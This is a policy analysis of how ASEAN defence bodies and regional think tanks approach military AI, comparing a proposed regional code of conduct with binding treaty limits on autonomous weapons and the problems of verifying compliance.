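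The AI work that the two bodies made public in 2025 and 2026 is mostly discussion. The Centre's main event is the annual Digital Defence Symposium, which it organises with RSIS. In July 2025 a panel there considered how forces could combine AI and autonomous systems with human judgement, according to the British government's *UK strengthens cyber defence cooperation across Asia-Pacific region*. RSIS's *The 3rd Digital Defence Symposium* (2025) describes no panel or discussion group whose main subject was AI.

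AI was more prominent a year later, at the July 2026 symposium, which brought together more than 300 people from 35 countries, according to MINDEF's *Defence Officials and Experts Discuss Building Digital and Information Resilience* (2026). Joseph Leong, the top civil servant in Singapore's defence ministry, spoke at the official dinner about AI agents that hunt for malicious software and act at machine speed. He told the guests, "Machines cannot carry responsibility — people and institutions must" (Leong, 2026, *Opening Remarks by Permanent Secretary (Defence), Mr Joseph Leong*). He also said the symposium must not be just a "talk-shop".

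Singapore's plans for its year as ADMM chair are more concrete, but they concern cyber security. The Centre and UNIDIR held a workshop on cyber norms in April 2026 and scheduled another for August. Leong said Singapore would work with the other members to turn the results into implementation guidelines. In 2027, Singapore will also host the first ASEAN Regional Cyber Exercise, a practical exercise for military cyber teams. The organisers could include an attack on an AI system, such as feeding false data to target-recognition software, but they have not announced one.

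Neither the Centre nor the Cyber Defence Network has announced a common test for military AI or a standard for human oversight. The Centre's monthly reports on trends in digital technology may well deal with AI, and the Network's roadmap may provide for it too. The NADI participants noted that most existing initiatives were civilian and that the defence side remained underdeveloped. Leong said that senior officials and commanders could not leave accountability to "IT teams", so the cyber bodies would have to involve those leaders.

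### How a disaster-relief exercise could lead to a common measure

Disaster relief is the least controversial place to begin. In November 2026, India and ASEAN committed to responsible and ethical AI in disaster management, including early warning and response coordination (IANS, *India, ASEAN commit to ethical use of AI in disaster management*, 2026). The defence ministers have also approved a new search-and-rescue exercise, listed among the ADMM's concept papers. Singapore's regional disaster-relief coordination centre is on the same naval base as the Centre of Excellence, so the two staffs could easily plan something together.

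The aim would be a confidence-building measure, a step that makes one country's military activity more predictable to another, so that neither mistakes a routine operation for an attack. Here is a hypothetical exercise in which a typhoon strikes near the maritime border of two member states and both send drones to help:

1. **Planning.** The participants agree which actions a person must approve, such as each drop of supplies and any flight across the border. Each force explains what its software does and who can recall its drones.
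2. **Table-top exercise.** The organisers introduce errors. The software marks an empty village as full of survivors, and a drone crosses the border without warning. Observers time how long the officers take to notice and record whom they call.
3. **Field exercise.** The forces fly real drones over a cleared area. They log every recommendation by the software, along with each approval and each occasion when an operator overrules it.
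4. **Review.** The teams compare their logs. Suppose they find that operators approved almost everything within seconds, and that a neighbour's radar crew mistook the stray drone for a spy flight.
5. **Drafting.** Officers write a one-page notice giving a drone's area, time and purpose, whether it is armed, and the telephone number of someone who can recall it. They also set a minimum time for checking a recommendation when lives are not in immediate danger.
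6. **Adoption.** The participants try out both measures in the next exercise. A working group then sends the notice through senior officials to the ministers, who could adopt it as a voluntary practice for all military drone flights near maritime borders.

The final step matters most because it extends a relief procedure to ordinary military operations. Abdul Rahman hopes that joint exercises will lead to measures such as notice of drone flights near maritime borders. Such notice would be harder to introduce where the border is disputed, since a government might fear that giving it would imply acceptance of its neighbour's claim. The drafters could address this by stating that a notice does not affect any claim.

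### Whether these habits would carry over to weapons

Critics can reasonably object that relief work is poor preparation for using weapons. Flood victims want rescuers to find them, whereas an enemy hides, jams signals and sets out decoys. An operator who drops food in the wrong place can usually send more, but no one can undo a missile strike. Relief crews also do not have to judge whether a person is a lawful target or whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. Governments have more reason for secrecy in combat, so their openness about rescue drones may not extend to armed ones.

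Norms are hard to put into military practice even after governments have accepted them. The Strategist's *ASEAN cyber norms need broad stakeholder engagement* lists bringing the agreed cyber norms into defence operations as one of the biggest hurdles.

Supporters have a good reply, at least about the notice. It reduces the chance that a radar crew will misread a flight in peacetime, whether the drone carries food, a camera or a missile. Its value does not depend on a drone operator's habits in battle.

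Their reply is weaker on human oversight. Some lessons should carry over to weapons, such as how quickly operators start approving recommendations without checking them, but officers would have to practise under conditions closer to combat before anyone could rely on those lessons. Abdul Rahman's maritime exercise would be a useful intermediate stage, because a crew using software to judge a ship's intentions is already making part of the decision that could precede an attack. A later exercise could add decoys, a simulated weapon and a military lawyer. If governments refused to go beyond rescue work, the critics would be right about the approach's limits.

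To test the claim, the organisers could run a simulated engagement with planted errors and compare officers who had trained with AI in relief exercises to those who had not. If the trained group caught no more errors, there would be little reason to think the habits carry over.

The more important evidence would come from outside the exercises. Member states that dispute the same waters would have to start notifying one another of real drone flights, including armed ones, and keep doing so during a period of tension. Their armed forces would also have to write the oversight minimum into their own weapons rules. The 2027–2030 cycle of the ADMM-Plus working groups is long enough for a first attempt. If it produces more symposiums and rescue exercises but neither of these changes, ASEAN will have gained some useful cooperation but little influence over how its members use weapons.

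## The case for a regional code on military AI

Supporters of a regional code want governments to agree on rules for military AI now, without waiting for joint exercises to produce them. They worry mainly that each of the eleven armed forces will otherwise develop its own habits, and that neighbours will misread one another in a crisis.

*ASEAN and the military applications of AI*, a 2024 article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, made an early proposal for a separate code of conduct for military AI. It describes how ASEAN states could use AI against "grey-zone" tactics, meaning pressure that stops short of armed attack. For example, a government could use software to predict from past ship movements where the next incident is likely, and send more patrols there. The article also warns that such systems could feed an arms race in the South China Sea.

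The proposed code would keep to "clear, non-controversial guidelines" while "banning high-risk use". It would be hard to do both, because governments might easily agree to keep records of how they use AI but disagree most about which uses are dangerous enough to ban. The later proposals from Southeast Asian defence institutes have the same difficulty.

### The Pattaya meeting

The institutes made most of these proposals at a NADI meeting in Pattaya, Thailand, from 26 to 29 August 2025. The Thai armed forces' Strategic Studies Center organised the meeting, and the centre's director, Major General Nirut Duangpanya, chaired it. According to the chairman's report, the institutes that attended were from Brunei, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam.

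Cambodia was the only ASEAN member at the time without a representative. The report gives no reason, but Thai and Cambodian forces had fought along their border the month before. The absence probably had little to do with the subject. Lieutenant General Nem Sowathey of Cambodia's defence ministry had attended NADI's annual meeting in Malaysia that spring and asked the ASEAN defence ministers to put more emphasis on new technologies, including AI, according to NADI's *Chairman’s Report of the Track II Network* (2025).

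Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines each sent two institutes to Pattaya, bringing the number of country papers to twelve. Eight of the twelve speakers were military officers, and some of the institutes belong to defence ministries, but the papers present the institutes' views, not government policy.

Participants in the discussion cited the wars involving Ukraine and Israel, where armed forces had used AI for facial recognition, drones and battlefield decisions. They saw advantages, but also a risk of depending on foreign technology companies and commercial satellites. They feared that soldiers who relied too much on AI would become worse at making decisions themselves. Some wanted ASEAN to treat AI as a new domain of defence alongside land, sea, air, space and cyber.

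### What the institutes asked for

The Indonesian armed forces' research centre had the most developed plan for a code. At the spring meeting it had asked only for an "ASEAN AI Security Framework" to deal with AI in cyber security and with threats such as disinformation. By August its proposal covered military AI as a whole. Brigadier General Tarsisius Yoga Pranoto recommended a Code of Responsible Military AI containing ethical principles, "usage limitations" and procedures for accountability. A permanent working group of soldiers, technologists and policymakers under the ADMM would draft regulations and ethical standards.

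First Admiral Ruby Alamsyah, from Indonesia's defence university, went further by asking for a legally binding code with "operational limits" on the deployment of AI. He also wanted a regional centre for sharing intelligence about AI threats, and tests to protect systems against "data poisoning", in which an attacker plants false examples in the data a system learns from.

Brunei's defence institute proposed a Defence AI Code of Practice with common standards for oversight and handling incidents. Siti Nurnabilah Haji Abd Rahman presented the code along with a proposal for a research consortium, whose members would pool money, experts and equipment for projects such as tracking ships. The consortium would make the region less dependent on outside suppliers.

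The ministers did not use the phrase "human-in-the-loop" in their 2025 Joint Statement, although the paper from Brunei says the statement stresses such oversight. The proposed code is supposed to formalise principles that ASEAN states already share, but a requirement to keep a human in the loop would be a new commitment that governments would have to negotiate.

| Institute | Proposal | Legal force | Limits on use | Oversight |
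|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian armed forces' research centre | Code of Responsible Military AI | "Normative document", so probably voluntary | "Usage limitations", with no examples | Permanent ADMM working group, with no stated power to check compliance |
| Indonesian defence university | Regional code of conduct | Binding | "Operational limits", with no examples | "Joint monitoring mechanisms", but no body named |
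| Brunei's defence institute | Code of Practice and research consortium | "Normative framework", so probably voluntary | None stated | Common standards, but no body named |
| Vietnam's defence strategy institute | Code of AI governance with guidelines | "Legal foundation", which could mean either | None stated | No body named |
| Philippine defence college | ASEAN guidelines on responsible use | Not stated | Existing law of armed conflict | No body named |
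| Philippine armed forces' strategy office | ASEAN Guide's principles, extended to defence | Not stated | "Robust safeguards", with no examples | No new body |
| Malaysia's defence and security institute | Common guidelines first, binding policies later | Binding in the long term | None stated | No body named |
| Laos's military history department | Shared framework of ethical guidelines | Not stated | None stated | Existing ADMM platforms |
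| Myanmar's armed forces training office | Shared framework for responsible and ethical use | Not stated | None stated | Existing ASEAN mechanisms |

The other three papers did not propose a code. Thailand's Colonel Piyaphan Phanwiroj wanted shared ethical standards and "monitoring mechanisms", and the papers from RSIS and Malaysia's defence university relied on existing bodies.

Only the Indonesian defence university wanted a binding code from the start. Malaysia's institute wanted binding policies eventually, but said these were for cross-border coordination and development in areas such as disaster management. A treaty on sharing flood data would fit that description, so the institute's support for binding rules does not show that it wanted to restrict weapons.

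The Vietnamese proposal is harder to classify. Senior Colonel Vu Cao Dinh said that a code would give responsible AI development a "legal foundation", which suggests a treaty. But Nguyen Khanh and Huy San, writing in the Vietnamese defence journal, call the 2025 Joint Statement "an important legal framework", although it is not legally binding. Dinh may have been using "legal" in the same loose sense.

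The papers contain even less about what armed forces should not do. Only the two Indonesian institutes proposed limits specific to AI, and neither named a use it wanted to limit. Christine Lisette Castillo of the Philippine defence college wanted guidelines that would make military AI conform to the law of armed conflict, which already applies to it. Captain James Ramon Jr of the Philippine armed forces suggested the European Union's AI Act as one model for extending the ASEAN Guide to defence, although the Act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

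None of the institutes proposed inspections. The Indonesian working group would write rules and help people talk to one another, but the plan does not assign anyone to check whether armed forces followed them. Phanwiroj and Alamsyah both called for monitoring mechanisms, but it is unclear from the chairman's report whether these would track the technology's risks or the conduct of governments.

### What the meeting recommended

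The participants agreed on five recommendations to the ADMM. The first was that the ADMM "should develop" a Code of Responsible Military AI and a separate Defence AI Code of Practice, both on using AI ethically, transparently and accountably. The codes should be consistent with international humanitarian law and the ASEAN Guide.

These are the titles that the Indonesian armed forces and Brunei had proposed, placed side by side. One code could set out principles and limits and the other practical procedures, but the participants did not explain how the two would differ or why ASEAN needed both.

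The recommendations left out several stronger ideas from the country papers. The participants did not ask for a binding code or for limits on particular uses. They also omitted the permanent working group, although some had suggested "working clusters" and technical groups during the discussion. They endorsed the report together, so proposals with little support were unlikely to be included.

The remaining four recommendations deal mostly with cooperation:

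- The ADMM could look into a regional centre for sharing intelligence on AI threats, and add AI security to the work of existing bodies.
- It could encourage cooperation with companies, outside partners and ASEAN's civilian AI and cyber bodies.
- It should promote the use of AI in the ADMM-Plus working groups, the defence industry, military education and confidence-building measures.
- It should develop a long-term roadmap for research, skills and regulation that gives member states "balanced access to technology".

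NADI's (2025) short summary of the meeting weakens the first recommendation further. It says members recommended that the ADMM "consider developing a code of AI governance", which replaces the two titles with Vietnam's and turns advice to write a code into advice to consider writing one. A minister who read only the summary would think the meeting was much more tentative than it was.

### What a code would have to add

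A code that simply called for ethical, transparent and accountable use would add almost nothing to the 2025 Joint Statement, in which the ministers already agreed to promote "accountable and responsible use". To be worth negotiating, it would have to fill some of the statement's gaps. The institutes supplied parts of the answer, and a useful code could combine them as follows:

1. **Scope.** The code would list the systems it covers. It should include decision-support systems as well as autonomous weapons, or a ministry could avoid it by having an officer press the final button.
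2. **Limits.** Governments would name at least one thing their forces will not do with AI. They would also need a rule on human supervision for the uses they allow.
3. **Testing.** Each ministry would test a system before fielding it, including against the data poisoning that Alamsyah described. It could tell the other ministries that it had done the tests without revealing the results.
4. **Incidents.** Forces would keep the system's records after an accident and contact any neighbour affected within a fixed time. This would give some content to Brunei's idea of common standards for incident management.
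5. **Review.** Ministries would report each year on how they had applied the code, and the ministers would return to the text on a fixed date.
6. **A responsible body.** A working group like the one the Indonesian armed forces' centre proposed would receive the reports and prepare the review.

In the earlier example of a navy drone that sinks a fishing boat, the navy only has to name a responsible officer under the 2025 Joint Statement. Under a code with these provisions, it would also have to call the neighbour's duty officer, keep the drone's records and confirm that it had tested the target-recognition software on small civilian boats. If it had skipped the test, the neighbour could point to a specific breach. The two governments might still disagree about who was to blame, but they could base their arguments on records that the navy had a duty to keep.

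All of this could be voluntary. A precise voluntary code would be more useful in the fishing boat case than a binding one that required only "ethical" use, because the neighbour would know which steps to ask about. Legal force would matter more for the limits, which a government under military pressure has the strongest reason to abandon.

A common code could also help ASEAN states when they buy military AI. The Pattaya participants worried about dependence on foreign suppliers, and a small navy has little power to make a drone manufacturer disclose how often its software mistakes one type of boat for another. A manufacturer would find it harder to refuse if eleven defence ministries asked for the same test data before buying. None of the institutes made this argument, but it would give governments a selfish reason to support the testing provisions.

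### Vague wording and duplication

Critics who expect a code to be vague can cite the Pattaya recommendations. The institutes could explore ideas without committing their governments, yet they dropped the words "operational limits" from their common text. Eleven governments negotiating by consensus would probably find it harder to keep such wording.

Supporters could reply that a code does not have to settle everything at once. Dinh proposed a code "along with accompanying guidelines". Ministers could agree on a short text and leave the technical details to guidelines that officials update as systems change. This would work well for testing and incidents, since no government would have to give up a weapon. It wouldn't make limits easier to agree on, so a first code would probably be stronger on procedure than on restrictions.

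The objection about duplication is partly right. ASEAN's military cyber centre already lets members share details of malicious software, and a new AI threat centre would do similar work with many of the same people. At Pattaya there was "a strong call to maximize current mechanisms". A government that had to find staff for a code, a threat centre, a research consortium and a permanent working group could reasonably ask which of them it needed.

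A regional code would not need a new institution. The existing cyber bodies could help write it, as the Malaysian defence university suggested. The code would not duplicate any current ASEAN text, because the ASEAN Guide excludes purely military systems and the 2025 Joint Statement contains no procedures.

The permanent working group is also easier to justify than the threat centre. Nguyen Khanh and Huy San note that many technical experts know little about law or ethics, while specialists in those subjects may not understand AI well enough to judge its risks. A group that included both, and serving commanders, would be better placed to write rules on the use of force than a meeting of cyber specialists.

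### Enforcement and the South China Sea

None of the twelve papers proposed a penalty for breaking a code. Even the binding version would depend on ASEAN's institutions, which cannot enforce it.

A code can work without penalties if each side benefits when the others comply. In October 2025 the defence ministers commended several existing arrangements for reducing accidents, including the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea and ASEAN's guidelines for air and maritime encounters (ADMM (2025), *Kuala Lumpur Joint Declaration*). A captain signals clearly to a foreign warship partly because a collision would harm both crews. Countries could have a similar reason to tell their neighbours about a stray drone.

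This reply applies less well to rules about decisions made inside a command post. A radar crew can see a drone cross a border but not whether an officer studied the target for ten minutes or approved it in two seconds. Governments could not easily confirm that others were following a rule on human supervision, so they would be less confident about following it themselves. Requiring forces to keep records and produce them after an incident would help, but only once something had gone wrong.

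The negotiations over a South China Sea code of conduct are a discouraging precedent. ASEAN and China adopted a declaration on conduct there in 2002, and in October 2025 the ADMM was still looking forward to the "early conclusion" of a fuller code. Abdul Rahman told Free Malaysia Today that these prolonged negotiations gave more reason for pessimism than optimism. A government might conclude that the technology would change before anyone signed a military AI code.

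The South China Sea talks are an imperfect comparison because they include China and concern rival claims at sea. ASEAN could write a military AI code without any outside power's agreement. But the code would restrict its members' forces and not China's, which is a serious drawback for a country that expects to face Chinese ships.

Supporters could avoid much of this problem by starting with rules that would barely weaken a member state in a conflict with an outsider. Vietnam or the Philippines would be no weaker against China if it tested its target-recognition software properly or agreed to telephone Malaysia after an accident. A ban on drones that attack without an operator's approval could put them at a disadvantage, because an enemy could jam communications and prevent the operator from giving it. Governments facing that threat would want a much stronger reason to accept a ban.

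ASEAN's members would not all have to adopt a code at the same time. According to NADI's record of its spring meeting, Arielle Ann Nicole Lopez of the Philippine defence college recommended more operational cooperation among selected member states and argued that it would not weaken ASEAN's unity. Lopez was not discussing AI, but a few governments could try out a code in the same way and invite the others to join. The code would lack ASEAN's endorsement at first, but the trial would give the remaining governments some evidence of what the procedures cost.

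### The official response

The Pattaya participants asked the chairman to send their report to the defence ministers through ADSOM, the meeting of senior defence officials. When the ministers met in Kuala Lumpur two months later, they did not mention a code in their declaration.

The omission doesn't mean that the ministers had rejected the idea, because two months was a short time for a proposal that would normally start in a working group of officials. On the eve of the meeting, Malaysia's defence minister said that AI "must enhance security, not create new risks", according to The Star. Both supporters of a code and those who prefer voluntary principles would agree with that.

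NADI scheduled its next annual meeting for Manila in April 2026. People's Army Newspaper, published by Vietnam's armed forces, reported that ASEAN's senior defence officials heard about the outcomes of NADI's annual conference at an online meeting (ADSOM). The Philippine official Ignacio Madriaga chaired the session on 26 August 2026. Bernama's report on it, *Philippines Defence Official Calls For Preserving Asean Solidarity*, emphasises ASEAN's solidarity and its freedom from outside influence. Neither report mentions a code on military AI.

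There is no public sign that the ministers have adopted the Pattaya recommendation, opened negotiations on it or turned it down. Angeles's account of their meeting in Cebu two months later reports none of these steps.

Singapore will have to decide whether to raise a regional code as chair in 2027. Abdul Rahman, who wrote the only Singaporean paper at Pattaya, preferred to begin with existing platforms, so the idea has no obvious sponsor in Singapore. Indonesia, Brunei or Vietnam could still put forward a draft. The timing would suit them, because the ADMM's current work plan covers 2023 to 2026 and the next one could include a code, or at least a group of officials to write one.

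## The case for binding limits on autonomous weapons

The institutes at Pattaya asked for a code but did not name any use of AI that armed forces should give up. Supporters of binding limits start with the question of which uses those should be. They want governments to renounce the most dangerous autonomous weapons by treaty, either among ASEAN's members or in an agreement open to every country.

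### Why supporters want law

Supporters of binding limits mainly argue that military competition would weaken a voluntary principle. Ngô Di Lân of the Diplomatic Academy of Vietnam wrote in the Lowy Institute's *Time for an ASEAN agreement on lethal AI* that a weapon with less human oversight acts faster and can search for targets longer, but is more likely to hit the wrong one. Suppose two navies have endorsed a principle of human oversight, and one learns that the other's drones now fire without waiting for an operator. Its admirals will want the same, and they can probably find a reading of "oversight" that allows it. Under a treaty, their government would have to break a legal commitment or withdraw from it.

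Some evidence suggests that restraint is already weakening. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral humanitarian organisation, reviewed current practice in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly away from civilians, and almost always with an operator who can intervene. The ICRC sees a recent trend towards loosening these constraints. Governments also disagree about which limits existing law imposes, so a government can loosen its own constraints and still maintain that it is obeying the law.

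Most ASEAN forces will import these weapons, and Ngô argues that foreign doctrine will come with them, in the pre-loaded software and training courses. The seller will not have written that doctrine for Southeast Asia's crowded sea lanes. For example, a default setting might give an operator four seconds to cancel a strike because that suited the seller's navy in open ocean. A buyer bound only by a voluntary principle has little reason to pay for a change, but a legal requirement would force the seller to make the change or lose the contract. Manufacturers might benefit too. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues that clear rules would spare developers costly redesigns.

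Small states also have the most to lose from an arms race. Michael Picard, an arms-control researcher, asked in The Diplomat how Laos or Cambodia could hope to respond to automated arsenals beyond their borders. The campaign group Nonviolence International Southeast Asia warned in *Key Elements of the Treaty Banning Fully Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021) that fully autonomous weapons were far more expensive than others, so poorer countries would always fall behind.

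The argument about money has become weaker. Ngô describes the weapons as increasingly cheap, and a poor country may see a cheap drone as its best chance of stopping an expensive ship. But low prices also let armed groups and criminals buy the weapons. A government facing an insurgency or a border dispute would gain from a treaty that kept the weapons off the market, provided the main producers joined.

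### The proposals for a regional agreement

Ngô first called for binding rules in 2024, in Fulcrum's *Beyond the Guide*. *Beyond the Guide* proposed that ASEAN's members start discussing a binding treaty or code of conduct for high-risk AI, especially military AI. The agreement would cover autonomous weapons as well as data governance, biased algorithms and the use of the most advanced AI models in critical decisions. Each government would also appoint an "AI ambassador" to ASEAN's civilian working group.

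Ngô conceded that binding measures would be far harder to agree on than voluntary guidance. Covering both biased software and autonomous missiles would make agreement harder still, because different ministers in different ASEAN pillars handle the two issues. A disagreement over either could delay the whole text.

The Lowy Institute article, which Ngô wrote during Malaysia's year as chair, leaves out the civilian subjects. It proposes a "narrow, time-bound agreement", modelled on the region's nuclear-weapon-free zone, with these provisions:

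1. Members would prohibit systems that can select and strike human targets "without further oversight". A drone that finds soldiers by their body heat and attacks them is an obvious case.
2. A person would hold a veto over "any lethal action", which would include an attack on a crewed ship or vehicle.
3. Governments would notify one another of weapons tests and set up a hotline for incidents.
4. For at least three to five years, members would not deploy the riskiest autonomous weapons. They would use the time to write doctrine, laws and safeguards.
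5. The agreement would enter into force once a set number of governments had ratified it. A reluctant member could stay out without stopping the others.
6. Outside powers operating in the region could observe the agreement, and members would invite them to respect its rules.

The word "veto" suggests a power to stop an attack rather than a duty to approve it, so the provision seems to permit a human on the loop. Ngô fears that autonomous weapons will leave people only seconds to intervene, but the wording would allow a system that gave the operator two seconds to veto an attack. To prevent this, the drafters would need to add a minimum time, or at least a test of whether the operator could understand the situation in time to stop the attack.

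The moratorium also needs work. Ngô does not define the riskiest weapons, and a pause in deployment would let governments keep buying and storing them. It is unclear whether the ban on striking people would expire with the moratorium.

Even so, this agreement would change the outcome in the earlier case of the navy drone that sinks a fishing boat. The ban on human targets might not apply, because the drone was searching for vessels. But sinking a crewed boat is a lethal action, so the navy would have broken the agreement if nobody could have cancelled the attack. Naming a responsible officer would not excuse it.

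Ngô points out that ASEAN's foreign ministers expressed concern in 2025 about the "negative consequences" of autonomous weapons for regional stability. The defence ministers did not mention such weapons in their own statement, so the proposal might have a better chance if it went to the foreign ministers first.

### The ICRC's two-part approach

Governments discuss a global treaty on autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Since 2021 the ICRC has urged governments to prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict all the others. It counts landmines and ships' anti-missile guns as autonomous weapons, but not decision-support systems.

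Its reasoning starts with the commander who activates the weapon. That person does not know exactly what it will strike, or when. To obey international humanitarian law, the commander must therefore judge beforehand whether every strike it might make would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. The ICRC would prohibit two kinds of weapon for which this is especially difficult:

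- **Unpredictable weapons**, whose functioning and effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain. The ICRC thinks weapons that use machine learning are likely to have this problem, along with some swarms.
- **Weapons that target people directly.** A soldier who surrenders or is badly wounded after the weapon's launch is no longer a lawful target, and the machine may not recognise the change. The ICRC also considers such weapons ethically unacceptable.

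Armed forces could use other autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, because the status of other objects can change. In the ICRC's example, a civilian bus that temporarily carries troops might be a lawful target when a drone takes off but be back in normal service, and protected, when the drone arrives. The treaty would also limit the area, duration and number of attacks and keep the weapons away from places where civilians are present. As far as feasible, users would have to be able to supervise a weapon and switch it off. Otherwise, the weapon would need a mechanism to destroy or disable itself.

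Under these rules, the navy in the fishing boat case would be at fault as soon as it launched the drone into waters where people were fishing. The neighbouring government would not have to show what any officer knew at the moment of the attack.

The ICRC bases its confidence in binding limits on earlier treaties. Governments restricted landmines in 1980 and tightened the rules in 1996. In 1997 a large majority banned anti-personnel mines, but anti-vehicle mines stayed legal. Governments also prohibited blinding lasers before anyone had fielded them, and the ICRC concludes that early bans work best.

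The laser precedent only partly fits autonomous weapons, since many are already in service. There may still be time to ban those that target people. AsiaOne's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported in August that fully autonomous weapons were not known to have attacked human targets. But Ngô cites a UN report on Libya that described drones that may have pursued retreating fighters without a link to an operator.

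By that month, the draft text in Geneva no longer limited autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, and it had no ban on targeting people. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed wording for both rules. Its ban on targeting people would prohibit autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", much as the mine ban prohibits mines triggered that way. The ICRC still wanted governments to negotiate from the draft. In November, however, they agreed only to two more years of talks, with no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

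States have a way around the consensus rule. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains that any party to the Convention can formally propose a new protocol under Article 8. If a majority of the parties agree, at least 65, the UN Secretary-General convenes a negotiating conference open to all states, including the ASEAN members that have not joined the Convention. A single government could not stop the conference, though it could refuse to sign the result.

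### The campaign in Southeast Asia

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of non-governmental groups, launched in Southeast Asia in 2019 with a strategy meeting in Bangkok. Picard wrote in The Diplomat that the campaign's main difficulty would be persuading governments with more immediate problems to act on a threat that seemed distant. Mitzi Austero, the regional organiser, pointed out that the region was still dealing with landmines and cluster bombs.

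Nonviolence International Southeast Asia has led much of the work since. In February 2020, it and a Philippine government office held the country's first national meeting on the subject. The meeting led to the organization's guide for officials, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021). In *Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technology, and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Austero, Lubang and colleagues (2020) found that much of Asia had no settled position and that few of the officials they consulted understood the technology. They expected the continent to divide into producers and buyers of autonomous weapons and called for a common regional position. They also warned that a country unable to build a complete weapon might still supply parts or software for one.

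After a series of workshops, the group and the Philippine mission in Geneva briefed ASEAN's diplomats there in July 2021. That month Nonviolence International Southeast Asia published fifteen elements for a treaty. The treaty would ban only weapons that leave humans "out of the loop", but it would ban developing them as well as using them. It would also protect engineers who objected to working on such weapons and secure assistance for victims.

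The least practical element would extend the treaty to components and software. The group acknowledges that phones and security cameras contain some of the same hardware as autonomous weapons, and it does not want to obstruct civilian AI. It would be very hard to write a rule that stopped a weapons maker from buying a camera chip but let a phone company buy it.

The campaign's largest public event in the region came in December 2023, when the Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs and Nonviolence International Southeast Asia organised a two-day meeting in Makati City, Metro Manila. The department's *Philippines Calls for Indo-Pacific Voices to Address Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Risks* (2023) described it as the first regional meeting on autonomous weapons. Its *SFA Manalo Called on Indo-Pacific States to Actively Shape Rules* (2023) reported that participants represented more than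 30 countries.

Campaigners have clearly gained access to the Philippine government, which supports a binding treaty, but how far they influenced that position is hard to tell. The campaign has had less visible success elsewhere. *Southeast Asia Can't Afford to Sit Out the "Killer Robots" Debate* (Liu, 2025) found that the positions of Southeast Asian states were still unclear six years after the Bangkok launch.

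The campaigners' demands have also changed. In 2019 they wanted an international ban on the use and development of lethal autonomous weapons. By August 2026 Stop Killer Robots was asking for both rules on human control and a ban on weapons that target people, a position close to the ICRC's.

### Would a ban remove useful defences?

A navy with only a few frigates needs the automatic guns that protect them from missiles. This was a strong objection to the complete ban that campaigners sought in 2019, but it is much weaker against the current proposals. The ICRC would regulate such guns without prohibiting them, and Ngô rejects a ban on all autonomy. A sentry gun on a border could also stay in service if a person approved each shot at a human being.

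Jamming is a bigger problem, as it would be for a strict regional code. Under Ngô's agreement, a coastal-defence drone that had lost its radio link could not lawfully attack a crewed ship, because nobody could call it off. The ICRC would still let the drone attack a warship if it could disable itself and operated only where no civilians were present, but fishing boats crowd many of the waters that small navies most want to defend.

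A prohibition based on the ICRC's concern about machine learning might also rule out the image-recognition software that makes a cheap drone accurate. Advocates can answer that the prohibition depends on whether the user can predict the weapon's effects. A system that stops learning before deployment and performs reliably in realistic tests might be allowed. Governments would still have to agree on how much testing is enough.

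### Weapons that members already own

Liu lists several weapons that a treaty's definition might cover, including the Palma guns on Vietnamese frigates, systems that protect tanks from missiles, and the loitering munitions that Indonesia and Malaysia have shown interest in. A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area and then dives on its target.

Small changes in the definition of autonomous weapons could greatly affect which weapons it covers. In May 2025 the Geneva expert group's definition covered weapons that "select and engage" a target. By December the definition in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) read "identify, select, and engage". With the extra word, a government might argue that its drone was exempt because an officer had identified the enemy squadron, even though the software chose which ship to hit. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*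 describes the functions in the definition as one of the most debated issues in a week of talks.

The two-part approach makes the definition less threatening, because a weapon that falls within it is not automatically illegal. Vietnam could keep its guns but might have to restrict their targets or show that the crew could switch them off. In a regional negotiation, ASEAN members could also review their arsenals and write exceptions for particular systems. They have less control in Geneva, where states outside the Convention can observe the talks but not vote. Liu sees this as a reason for more ASEAN members to join the Convention.

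### Checking compliance in software

Either a regional agreement or a global treaty would be difficult to verify. Inspectors can count missiles and recognise an anti-personnel mine by examining it. But two drones from the same production line may look identical even if only one requires an operator's approval to attack, because the difference could be a single software setting. A ministry could show inspectors the version that requires approval and load the other after they leave. Few ministries would let a neighbour read the code, since it might reveal how to fool the weapon.

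Armed forces could also stop complying very quickly. A country that has scrapped its missiles needs months or years to rebuild them, which gives its rivals some warning, but an air force might switch its drones to autonomous mode in minutes. Even a government that believed its neighbour was complying would have to prepare for that.

Neither Ngô's proposal nor the ICRC's list of necessary rules includes inspections. Ngô's test notifications and hotline would give neighbours some information, but each government would decide what to disclose. The ICRC says states must repeat a weapons review when new software changes how a weapon selects or attacks targets. But each state would review its own weapons, and its neighbours would have to trust the result.

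Advocates have a stronger case for limits that others can observe, such as caps on how long a drone stays in the air and how far it travels. Wreckage may also show whether a drone had a self-destruct device.

Outsiders cannot observe the human veto, so a treaty could require sealed records. After each mission, the force would calculate a digital fingerprint of the log, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, and deposit the code with a third party. Investigators could then detect later tampering, but not a log that was false from the start.

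Advocates can also point out that governments accept the duty to spare civilians even though they can't watch one another's command posts. That is a fair defence of a law without inspectors. But the lack of inspection weakens the claim that law would restrain competition much better than a voluntary principle, because governments are most tempted to abandon restraint when they suspect a rival of cheating.

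### Larger neighbours outside the agreement

An agreement among ASEAN's members alone, like a regional code, would not bind China's navy. A global treaty could overcome this problem, but only if the major powers joined. ABC News reported that activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language in Geneva. The ICRC admits that military powers have been reluctant to renounce anti-personnel mines before their potential adversaries do.

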